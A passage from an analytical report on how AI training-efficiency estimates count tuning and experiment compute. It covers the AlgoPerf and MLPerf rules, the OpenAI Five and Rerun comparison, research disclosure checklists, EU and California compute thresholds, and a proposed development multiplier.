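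The AlgoPerf competition shows how a fall in M can reverse a comparison. Entrants submit training algorithms, which the organizers run on 14 tasks. Some algorithms get five trials with different settings on each task. Others choose their own settings during a single run but get three times as long. The organizers repeat this whole process five times. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the average hours needed to evaluate each kind of submission, and the other figures in the table follow from those.

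| | Five trials | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per submission | 350 | 70 |
| Hours per submission | 3,469 | 1,847 |
| Hours per run | 9.9 | 26.4 |
| M, if one trial counts as the final run | 5 | 1 |

A single run took 2.7 times as long for the self-tuning algorithms as for the other group. When all five of the other group's trials are included, that group took 1.9 times as long, as the formula gives: (9.9 / 26.4) × (5 / 1) = 1.9. The hours don't measure efficiency at a fixed score, because they include runs that never reached the target and the two groups contained different algorithms. The example therefore shows only that the ranking can depend on whether tuning counts, not that self-tuning algorithms are better.

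### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI's Dota 2 project shows how a change in accounting can look like a gain in efficiency. OpenAI Five trained while its recipe and the game kept changing. Hernandez and Brown's fivefold gain comes from comparing OpenAI Five with Rerun, a second system that the team trained from scratch with the finished recipe.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the compute figures. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) when it beat the world champions in April 2019, and 820 when the team switched it off nine days later. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days over about two months. OpenAI Five therefore used 5.1 or 5.5 times as much compute as Rerun, depending on which total is used.

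The team used much of the first run to search for the recipe. They began with a network of 43 million parameters and enlarged it to 157 million after two months. They also added characters, items and actions, tried different hyperparameters, and adapted the system to three new versions of the game.

To avoid starting over after each change, they used a method they called surgery. When they widened a layer, for instance, they gave its new units random incoming weights but set the outgoing weights to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before and training could continue. More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many other attempts failed.

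Rerun needed none of this work because it started with the final network design and game version. Berner and colleagues write that they could not have trained Rerun first, since its setup relied on what they learned during the original run. So the original run's 820 petaflop/s-days include a great deal of search, and Rerun's 150 include none.

One could instead count all of OpenAI Five as development for Rerun. Rerun's total would then be 970 petaflop/s-days and its M would be 6.5. If OpenAI Five has an M of 1, the formula turns the 5.5-fold gain into a slight loss:

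5.5 × (1 / 6.5) ≈ 0.85

This overcorrects, because OpenAI Five was a finished product as well as an experiment. It had already beaten the world champions, and OpenAI trained Rerun partly to check how much surgery had saved.

A better comparison would use the original June 2018 recipe to train a model from scratch on the final version of the game, and measure how much compute it needed to match OpenAI Five. Nobody has published such a test. Without one, we cannot tell how much of the fivefold gain came from a better recipe, from leaving out the search, and from the changing game.

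Rerun also won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, so it probably reached OpenAI Five's skill level before using all 150 petaflop/s-days. The gain at equal skill would then be larger than fivefold. But the gain may not mean the recipe was better, since the repeated surgeries could have held OpenAI Five back.

The compute attributed to OpenAI Five also depends on whether the team restarted training, which need not change the total compute used. Berner and colleagues point out that after five months they could have restarted from scratch instead of performing surgery. The usual method of counting would then have left out the first five months of compute, although the team had still used it. They advise taking the OpenAI Five figure "with a large grain of salt", but say this warning doesn't apply to Rerun.

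Both figures leave out ablations and other small studies. They also cover only the chips that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of a run. Most of the rest went to playing practice games. The fivefold ratio would hold for total compute only if the omitted compute also fell fivefold.

Surgery itself probably saved a lot of development compute. By the paper's rough estimate, training from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. At 150 petaflop/s-days per run, this would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, although the team says it would likely have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. An efficiency estimate based only on final runs leaves out this saving.

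The two systems were also only two months apart. A fivefold gain in that time means that efficiency doubled every 25 days, which would be about 25,000-fold over a year. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing this rate with progress across a whole field over several years. Ho gives a similar example: GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would give 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Over such short periods, a one-time difference in how two developers use or count compute can account for most of the estimated gain.

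### Repeating, finding and sharing a recipe

Part of the difficulty is that people use training efficiency to answer several questions, each of which needs a different measure of compute. In the table, N is the number of training runs that use the recipe.

| Cost | Compute | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known recipe | F | How much does a developer need once the recipe is available? |
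| Finding the recipe and using it once | F + D, or M × F | How much did the first developer need? |
| Using a shared recipe | F + D / N | How much does each run cost after all users share the search? |

Final-run estimates measure the cost of repeating a known training recipe. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat. Nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, the price of three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), more efficient use of chips (2.5×) and better data (8×). The $73 doesn't include the experiments behind nanochat, but someone who copies the public code doesn't have to repeat them.

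The compute that the first developer needed includes the failed attempts. *RecRSI* (2026), which tests automated searches for better recommendation algorithms, counts GPU-hours for candidate algorithms and unsuccessful attempts as search compute and excludes the final retraining from that total. The third measure divides search compute among everyone who uses the result, as in the break-even calculations described earlier.

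A company trying to catch up with a leader usually pays between the first cost and the second. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what works could match the results for a fraction of the original cost. Suppose the leader's final run takes 1 unit of compute and its whole project takes 5.6 units (M = 5.6), and that better methods then cut the final run to a third of a unit.

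| Follower's position | Follower's M | Follower's total | Saving compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the full recipe | 1 | 0.33 | 17× |
| Repeats half of the development | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5× |
| Repeats all of the development | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3× |

A final-run estimate would give a threefold gain in every row. It therefore understates how much less compute a follower with the recipe would need than the leader used. Policymakers who want to know how soon many groups could train a particular model need to consider both the fall in final-run compute and how much of the leader's knowledge has spread.

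The two Chinese companies described earlier suggest that followers still do a lot of experimenting. Their final-run shares correspond to an M of about 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai, compared with 10.4 for OpenAI. These differences would multiply whatever gain their final runs showed by 2.4 for MiniMax and 1.3 for Z.ai. The ratios are based on company-wide spending in dollars, so the true savings could be quite different.

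MIRI calls the fall in compute needed to match earlier models catch-up progress. It distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic improvements would advance the most capable models if compute grew at a given rate. MIRI argues that an estimate of catch-up progress should include distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. A follower doesn't have to repeat the training of a larger model that another company has already trained.

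That is reasonable if the follower can use the larger model. MIRI acknowledges that this isn't always possible, citing a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. One commenter on MIRI's post added that the results would be less worrying for governance if cheap models depended on distillation, since someone would first have to train an expensive one. This would delay the first cheap copy of a new capability, but followers could still catch up once the expensive model became available.

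Another commenter objected that training compute has become a worse measure of what a capability costs, because reasoning models use more compute when they answer questions. MIRI's own comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrates this. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than the older Qwen2.5-72B with 11 times less training compute. But it generated about seven times as much text on a set of benchmarks, and by MIRI's preferred estimate the tests cost $38 to run, compared with $3.40 for the older model. MIRI replies that running costs are usually small for tasks that could be dangerous, citing a cyberattack tool that cost about $24 per success. For ordinary uses, where people run a model millions of times, the extra running cost could easily outweigh the savings in training.

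### Are better hyperparameters algorithmic progress?

In 2022, the Chinchilla study showed that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. Developers could fix this without a new architecture or optimizer, yet Ho lists the fix as one of two changes behind most of the efficiency gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found between the LSTM and the modern Transformer.

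Byrnes describes the Chinchilla result as correcting a mistake. He thinks Transformer hyperparameters have otherwise always been close to optimal. He suggests the mistake lasted for years partly because finding it took a very expensive sweep with many large training runs. If so, one of the largest gains in the usual estimates came from a search that those estimates leave out.

Byrnes is probably too confident about the other hyperparameters, given how much a better learning rate helped AdamW in the optimizer comparisons described earlier. But that baseline was a small model with copied settings, so it doesn't show that the leading companies tuned their own models badly.

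A stronger reason for treating tuning separately is that its gains are limited. Byrnes makes this argument about work that helps a model run well on particular chips. If a company buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, its engineers may bring it back to 60%, but this 1.5-fold improvement only returns the company to where it started. Tuning can work the same way. When a model grows and its old learning rate no longer suits it, a new sweep restores the lost efficiency. Once a sweep has found the best learning rate for a fixed architecture and dataset, further search can't improve on it.

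Still, better settings reduce the compute needed for a given score. Whether they count as algorithmic progress should depend partly on whether other developers can use them. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data is a lasting gain in knowledge for the whole field, while a learning rate that suits only one model is much less useful to anyone else.

The answer also depends on the purpose of the estimate. A forecast of how much compute future models will need should include gains from tuning, because developers will benefit from them. An estimate of how much a new optimizer or architecture contributed should exclude those gains by comparing the new method with a well-tuned baseline.

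### A price or an input to research?

People also disagree about how to classify the compute used for search. Ho defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. On this view, experiments are part of the effort that produces progress, much like researchers' time. Models of whether AI research could speed itself up often treat experiment compute this way, as an input alongside research effort.

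These models depend on a number called the returns to research, r. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that do their own research could produce faster and faster progress. Published estimates of r are very uncertain, with values both above and below 1.

Subtracting search compute from the gain would distort r if the model already counts experiments as an input. Suppose research effort, including experiments, quadruples while final-run compute falls fourfold, so r is 1. If M also triples, total compute falls by a factor of only 1.3, and using that figure would give an r of about 0.2. This would count the experiments twice, because they would both raise the input and lower the measured output. Final-run gains are therefore the right output for these models, as long as the input includes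 all the experiments.

The answer is different for someone who wants to know how much compute it took to create a model. Morrison and colleagues measured environmental impact, and the Olmo 3 experiments used electricity whether they are called research or production. By their figures, counting only the final runs would understate the impact by about a factor of five. A government estimating how much compute a new developer would need without access to anyone else's recipe should also include the experiments.

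## How do benchmark rules and disclosure requirements treat tuning compute?

Several public contests measure how fast entrants can train a model to a fixed score, and each needs a rule about tuning. The older contests leave tuning out of the measured time, while a newer one either limits it or counts it. Conferences and regulators also have to decide whether to include tuning when they ask developers how much compute they used.

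### DAWNBench and MLPerf

DAWNBench, which researchers at Stanford ran from November 2017 to April 2018, was the first contest with many entrants to rank systems by how long they took to train a model to a target accuracy. On ImageNet, the target was 93% top-5 accuracy. The best entries reached it in less than 30 minutes by April 2018, and later entries took less than 3 minutes.

The DAWNBench contest timed one training run, and none of its metrics measured the compute used for tuning. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How much progress have we made in neural network training?*, list it among the benchmarks that assume people already know the best hyperparameters. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, worried that entrants who tuned for speed might find settings that suited only the contest's own images,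 so they tested the fast models on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The models classified these about as well as a standard model did.

Timing one successful run also leaves out runs that fail even with good settings. When Coleman and colleagues ran several of the top entries five times each, one entry reached the target in only three of its runs. By the earlier formula C / p, reaching the target with that entry would take about 1.7 times the compute of one successful run on average, if failed runs take as long as successful ones.

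MLPerf Training started in 2018 and applies the same kind of measurement to more tasks. MLCommons, an industry group, now runs it and published a new round of results in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). The benchmark is meant mainly to compare hardware and software. In the main division, all entrants must train the same model in a mathematically equivalent way and may change only certain hyperparameters.

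MLPerf also lets a company adopt another entrant's hyperparameters for a task after the entries are in and resubmit its result, as long as it changes nothing else in its hardware or software. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that the organizers did not want to penalize entrants who lacked the resources for extensive searches. Several companies improved their results this way in the first two rounds. Slides from MLPerf (2020) add that hyperparameters carried over surprisingly well between systems of similar size.

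Letting entrants borrow each other's hyperparameters makes MLPerf fairer to companies with small search budgets, but no entrant's reported time includes the search. An MLPerf result therefore measures how long training takes once good settings are known. Entrants can also use more or faster chips, so a falling record doesn't by itself mean that training takes less compute. Entries to DAWNBench and the first round of MLPerf used anywhere from 2 to 640 processors.

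### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, the contest for training algorithms described in the previous section, also comes from MLCommons but has explicit rules for tuning. All entries train the same models on the same hardware, and each entrant must submit the same algorithm for every task, without adjusting it by hand for individual tasks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which describes this design, contrasts it with MLPerf's Open Division, where entrants may change the model and tune for each task without limit.

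The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Entrants chose between two sets of rules.

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Drawn from ranges the entrant declares once for all tasks | Fixed in advance or chosen during the run |
| Trials in each study | 5 | 1 |
| Studies for each task | 5 | 5 |
| Time limit for a run | The task's standard limit | Three times the standard limit |
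| Score for a task | Time of the fastest trial, median of the five studies | Time of the run, median of the five studies |
| Winner | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
| Time saved over the baseline | 28% | 8% |

Distributed Shampoo is a version of Shampoo, one of the matrix-based optimizers described earlier. Its baseline was NAdamW, a variant of AdamW. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* describes the winners as 28% and 8% "faster". The published times match those figures if the percentages are average reductions in training time across the eight main tasks. On that reading, the fixed-score gains are about 1.4× and 1.08×. On one task, which used an image classifier called ResNet-50, neither the winners nor the baselines reliably reached the target. The organizers recorded the time limit as the training time for all of them, so that task counted as a tie.

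Time spent tuning during a self-tuning run counts toward the measured time. Under the external tuning rules, the organizers limit the search to five trials and score only the fastest one. This is meant to imitate a user with five machines who tries five settings at once. The score reflects how long that user waits, but the five trials together use much more compute than the fastest one alone.

The difference changes which winner looks more efficient. On the seven main tasks that both completed, Distributed Shampoo took 24% less time than Schedule-Free AdamW, but it ran on five machines at once. If the user stops all five as soon as one reaches the target, the search takes 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 times as much machine time as Schedule-Free AdamW's self-tuning run. If the user then reuses the best settings on the same task, the break-even rule implies that Distributed Shampoo will have used less total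 machine time after about 13 runs.

The organizers cut the number of trials from 20 in the original design to five for the competition. Such a small limit favors algorithms that work with many different settings. In the 2023 tests, AdamW and NAdamW scored better than two older optimizers, largely because good search ranges for the older ones were hard to find.

An entrant can still do a lot of searching before the contest starts. Dahl and colleagues ran tens of thousands of tuning trials while developing their baselines, and they could use all of that work to choose the search ranges they declared. They concede that measuring the tuning behind a new algorithm is nearly impossible. Someone might try 1,000 methods on a few tasks and then present the one that worked as needing hardly any tuning. Dahl and colleagues think this "off the books" tuning does no harm if the algorithm also works on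 new tasks. That is reasonable for someone choosing an algorithm, but the 1,000 attempts still used compute.

The organizers added six altered versions of the main tasks, which entrants couldn't see beforehand, to check that algorithms worked on new tasks. Removing these hidden tasks from the scoring would have changed the ranking very little, and the organizers now want to drop them to save compute and effort. They acknowledge that the hidden tasks may have discouraged entrants from tuning too closely to the known ones, in which case the small change in ranking understates their value.

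The targets came from a much longer search than entrants could run. For each task, Dahl and colleagues ran four standard algorithms 200 times each and picked the best of the 800 results. They then trained with those settings 20 more times and used the median validation error as the target, so that one lucky run wouldn't set it. On ResNet-50, Distributed Shampoo, NAdamP and the external baseline each reached the target in at least one study, but only one entry in the competition reached it in three out of five studies. Most five-trial searches may be unable to reach a target that was found with 800 trials.

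### Separate scores for finding and reusing settings

Xiong and colleagues proposed giving each optimizer two scores. The end-to-end score includes tuning time and applies to a user who starts with an unfamiliar optimizer and task. The other score applies to a company that retrains the same model every day or week as new data arrives, using the settings it found the first time.

For the end-to-end test they used Hyperband, which stops weak trials early. They argued that measuring tuning compute with random search gives too high a figure, because random search runs every bad setting to the end, while a person would notice within a few steps that the error was growing. To test this, they asked people to find the best of ten learning rates, ranging from 0.00000001 to 10, for an image classifier. Participants could pause or stop a trial at any time. Their progress over time was closer to Hyperband's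 than to random search's.

Each search produces a record of the best accuracy found so far. Xiong and colleagues report the final accuracy and also a weighted average over the whole search, in which earlier results count more:

score = Σ λₜ · Pₜ, with λₜ proportional to T − t

Here Pₜ is the best accuracy found by time t, and T is the total time. With four equally spaced measurements, the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Suppose optimizer A reaches 88% at the first measurement and 90% at the other three, while optimizer B reaches 60%, 90%, 96% and 96%. A scores 89 and B scores 76, although B ends up with the better model. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, and final accuracy is a better measure for a user with plenty of time.

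The retraining test involved tuning each optimizer on part of a dataset and then training on all of it with the same settings. This checks whether a recipe stays good when someone reuses it, an assumption behind the break-even calculations described earlier.

They compared seven optimizers and found no clear winner. On two standard sets of small images, plain stochastic gradient descent, the oldest of the seven, was competitive with all the newer ones. Adam and its relatives generally did better on more complex tasks such as language, and Adam itself remained hard to beat. These results show much less progress than the papers introducing the newer optimizers had suggested. Most of those papers had reported beating Adam or gradient descent on particular tasks with the best settings.

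The end-to-end efficiency score roughly corresponds to the compute needed to find a recipe and use it once, as described in the previous section, and the score for retraining with known settings roughly corresponds to the compute needed to repeat it. Both tests measure the accuracy reached in a fixed time, so they don't directly measure the efficiency gain at a fixed score.

### What researchers have to report

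Contest organizers can control the search because they run the trials themselves, but readers of an ordinary paper depend on what the researchers choose to report. Dodge and colleagues, who proposed the curve of expected scores described earlier, also wrote a checklist for papers. For any experiment with a hyperparameter search, they asked for the range of each hyperparameter, the best settings, the number of trials, how the researchers chose settings, and either the curve or another measure of how scores vary with the number of trials.

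They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. No paper reported everything on the list.

| Item | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the data was split for training and testing | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation scores | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
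| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Three quarters of the 50 papers reported at least some of the best-performing settings, but only five reported how many trials it took to find them. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers that report the number of trials could be between about 3% and 22%. Most readers could repeat the best run more easily than they could estimate the size of the search that produced it.

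In its 2026 paper checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors whether they describe their hyperparameters and how they chose them. In the guidelines for a separate question on compute, it asks them to report the compute used by each experimental run and estimate the total. It also asks them to disclose whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed experiments.

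This last request covers most of what efficiency estimates leave out, but authors only have to say whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, not how much. They can comply by writing that preliminary experiments used additional compute, which is true of nearly every project. *LinMix* went further by giving GPU-hours, which show that the full project took 1.5 times as much compute as the experiments in the paper.

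Enforcement is also light. The conference rejects papers that omit the checklist, but authors can generally answer "no" to a question without being rejected for it if they give a reason. The answers appear with the published paper, so readers can see what the authors declined to report. The EMNLP figures come from papers written years before the current questions, so they don't measure how well authors comply now.

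In 2026, Morrison and colleagues reviewed developers' environmental reports for several families of language models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The reports covered only the final training runs of released models.

### The proposal for a development multiplier

Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report compute for every stage of training, including experiments. At a minimum, they ask for one multiplier, stated as "development cost was N× the final training cost". For Olmo 3, N is 4.6 when compute is measured in GPU-hours.

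This N is one less than the development multiplier M used here, because M also includes the final run. A project that used as much compute for experiments as for the final run has N = 1 and M = 2, and a reader who mistook that N for M would conclude that there were no experiments. The confusion over the earlier OLMo figure of about 50% came from a similar ambiguity. Publishing the two amounts of compute along with the ratio would prevent such confusion.

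If the older and newer developers each publish a multiplier, those two numbers are enough to correct a fixed-score gain for total compute. Readers can't tell from them how many trials a team ran or how well the team tuned its baseline.

### How the law counts training compute

Legal thresholds differ because lawmakers use compute mainly to identify models that might be dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider then has to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and other attacks. The total includes compute from activities meant to improve the model before release.

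The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Activity | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
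| Training models whose parameters the provider merges into the final one | Yes |
| Exploratory research that leads to more efficient training | No |
| Failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the finished model | No |
| Training a larger model to distill into this one | No |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No |

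A provider has to count the compute used to generate discarded data only if it uses the rest of the data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10. If the experiment fails and the provider throws everything away, it doesn't have to count any of the compute.

The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its listed examples don't include hyperparameter sweeps, but an ordinary sweep seems to qualify for the exclusion, since the final model takes a learning rate from it but none of the trained parameters. The same reasoning probably excludes a failed run that the provider abandons completely. If the provider resumes from a saved version of the run, the training up to that point contributed to the model's parameters and should count.

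This wording is harder to apply to autoresearch, where an AI agent chooses each experiment, because it isn't obvious that humans learned the lesson. A provider could reply that people decided to adopt the resulting recipe. The Commission says its list may change as technology evolves, and this wording seems likely to need clarifying.

Leaving out experiments can greatly reduce the counted total. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a final run, 10²⁴ to generate its training data and 3 × 10²⁵ for sweeps and other experiments. The project used 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, but only 7 × 10²⁴ counts, which is below the threshold.

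The exclusion makes sense if the threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do. Two companies could train identical models, one after years of experiments and the other from the published recipe. Counting the experiments might put the first model above the threshold and the second below it, even though they are equally dangerous. The weakness of the exclusion is that the experiments also reduce the compute later models need to reach a given capability, which is why *The Closing Window* argued that such thresholds may have to be lowered.

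When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, even though much of the smaller model's ability may come from that training. The compute the larger model uses to generate any private training text does count.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, defines training compute more narrowly than the EU does. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition does not mention synthetic data or experiments, so it is closer to final-run compute.

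None of these rules would give researchers a development multiplier. The EU guidelines, though not legally binding, do set a useful standard of accuracy. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and they should document their assumptions.

### Would disclosure reveal too much?

Companies could object that their compute figures are commercially sensitive. If a company already publishes the compute for its final run, publishing M would reveal how much compute the whole project used. Competitors could also infer from a high M that the recipe was hard to find and worth copying.

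But a multiplier doesn't tell competitors which experiments worked. DeepSeek published half of what is needed to calculate it, the GPU-hours for its final run. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending without revealing their recipes. The objection is stronger against a detailed breakdown by stage. Olmo 3's breakdown shows competitors that the team put a third of its development time into mid-training and choosing data.

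Confidential reporting is a possible compromise. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could collect figures on development compute in a similar way and publish averages or ranges. Researchers could then correct estimates for the field as a whole, but they couldn't check a claim about any one model.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the figures. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Experiments are probably harder to verify, since they consist of many small jobs, and a company could lower its M by labeling some of them as general research. A published M is therefore more informative if the developer describes what it includes.

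### Experiments shared between models

Another objection is that many experiments serve more than one model, and there is no single correct way to divide their compute among those models.

Final runs have the same problem, but developers report their compute anyway. According to Morrison and colleagues' figures, 92% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3's final runs went to base models that the Think and Instruct versions share. The 32-billion-parameter Think model took 1.22 million GPU-hours if all of its base model's compute is counted toward it, but only 0.66 million if that compute is split equally with the Instruct model. Either figure is acceptable as long as readers know how the shared compute was counted.

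Morrison and colleagues avoided the choice by giving one total for the whole family of models. This works well when a team develops a family together. For a large company with many overlapping projects, it would be better to list shared experiments separately and name the models that used them. The company could then give a range for M, excluding the shared work at the low end and including all of it at the high end. If the final run takes 100 units of compute, experiments for that model alone take 150, and shared experiments take 250, M is between 2.5 and 5.

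A range like that is wide but still useful, because if the ranges for two models didn't overlap, we would know that M differs between them.

### How much work would it take?

Reporting a tuning search takes far less compute than repeating it. Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took 4,270 runs and about 49,000 hours on machines with eight chips each, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours. The organizers think they could use 40% less compute by repeating each study three times instead of five. Even then, few research groups could run a comparison of that size for every new optimizer.

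A developer who has already run the experiments only needs to add up their compute. The European Commission converts chip time to FLOP by multiplying it by the chips' peak speed and average utilization, the same formula Denain and Wu used to estimate costs. This also works for a sweep if the developer measures the sweep's utilization separately.

Morrison and colleagues cite their own accounting as evidence that detailed reporting is practical, even for a project with six or more stages and several versions of a model. Their example shows that it can be done, but they work at a nonprofit that publishes most of its research, and they trained everything on one cluster. A company with thousands of researchers would have more trouble deciding which jobs belonged to which model. It could still produce a rough figure, and knowing M to within 30% would be enough to distinguish 1.7 from 5.6.

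Small academic teams may keep poor records of early experiments, especially those run on borrowed machines. If they reported even an approximate number of trials and the average length of a trial, they would be giving more information than 90% of the surveyed EMNLP papers did.

### A template for disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit in a short table. The example below adds invented details to the small project used to introduce M.

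| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Models and score covered | One model, 75% accuracy on a named test |
| Final-run compute | 1,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Search | 40 random trials, 400 H100-hours, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, all validation scores attached |
| Failed runs and other experiments | One failed run, 200 H100-hours |
| Synthetic data | None |
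| Shared or inherited work | Architecture and batch size from an earlier model, whose experiments are not included |
| Utilization during development | 20%, for a total of 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| M | 1.6 in GPU-hours, 1.3 in FLOP |
| Accuracy and method | Within 30%, from the cluster's job records |
| Baseline | Same number of trials, with its own search ranges and scores attached |

The two values of M differ because the chips did half as much arithmetic per hour during development. A developer who keeps most of this information secret could still publish M, the unit used to calculate it, and a list of what the total includes. If the developer claims that a new method is more efficient, the baseline row is the most important row to keep, because without it readers can't tell how much of the gain came from tuning.
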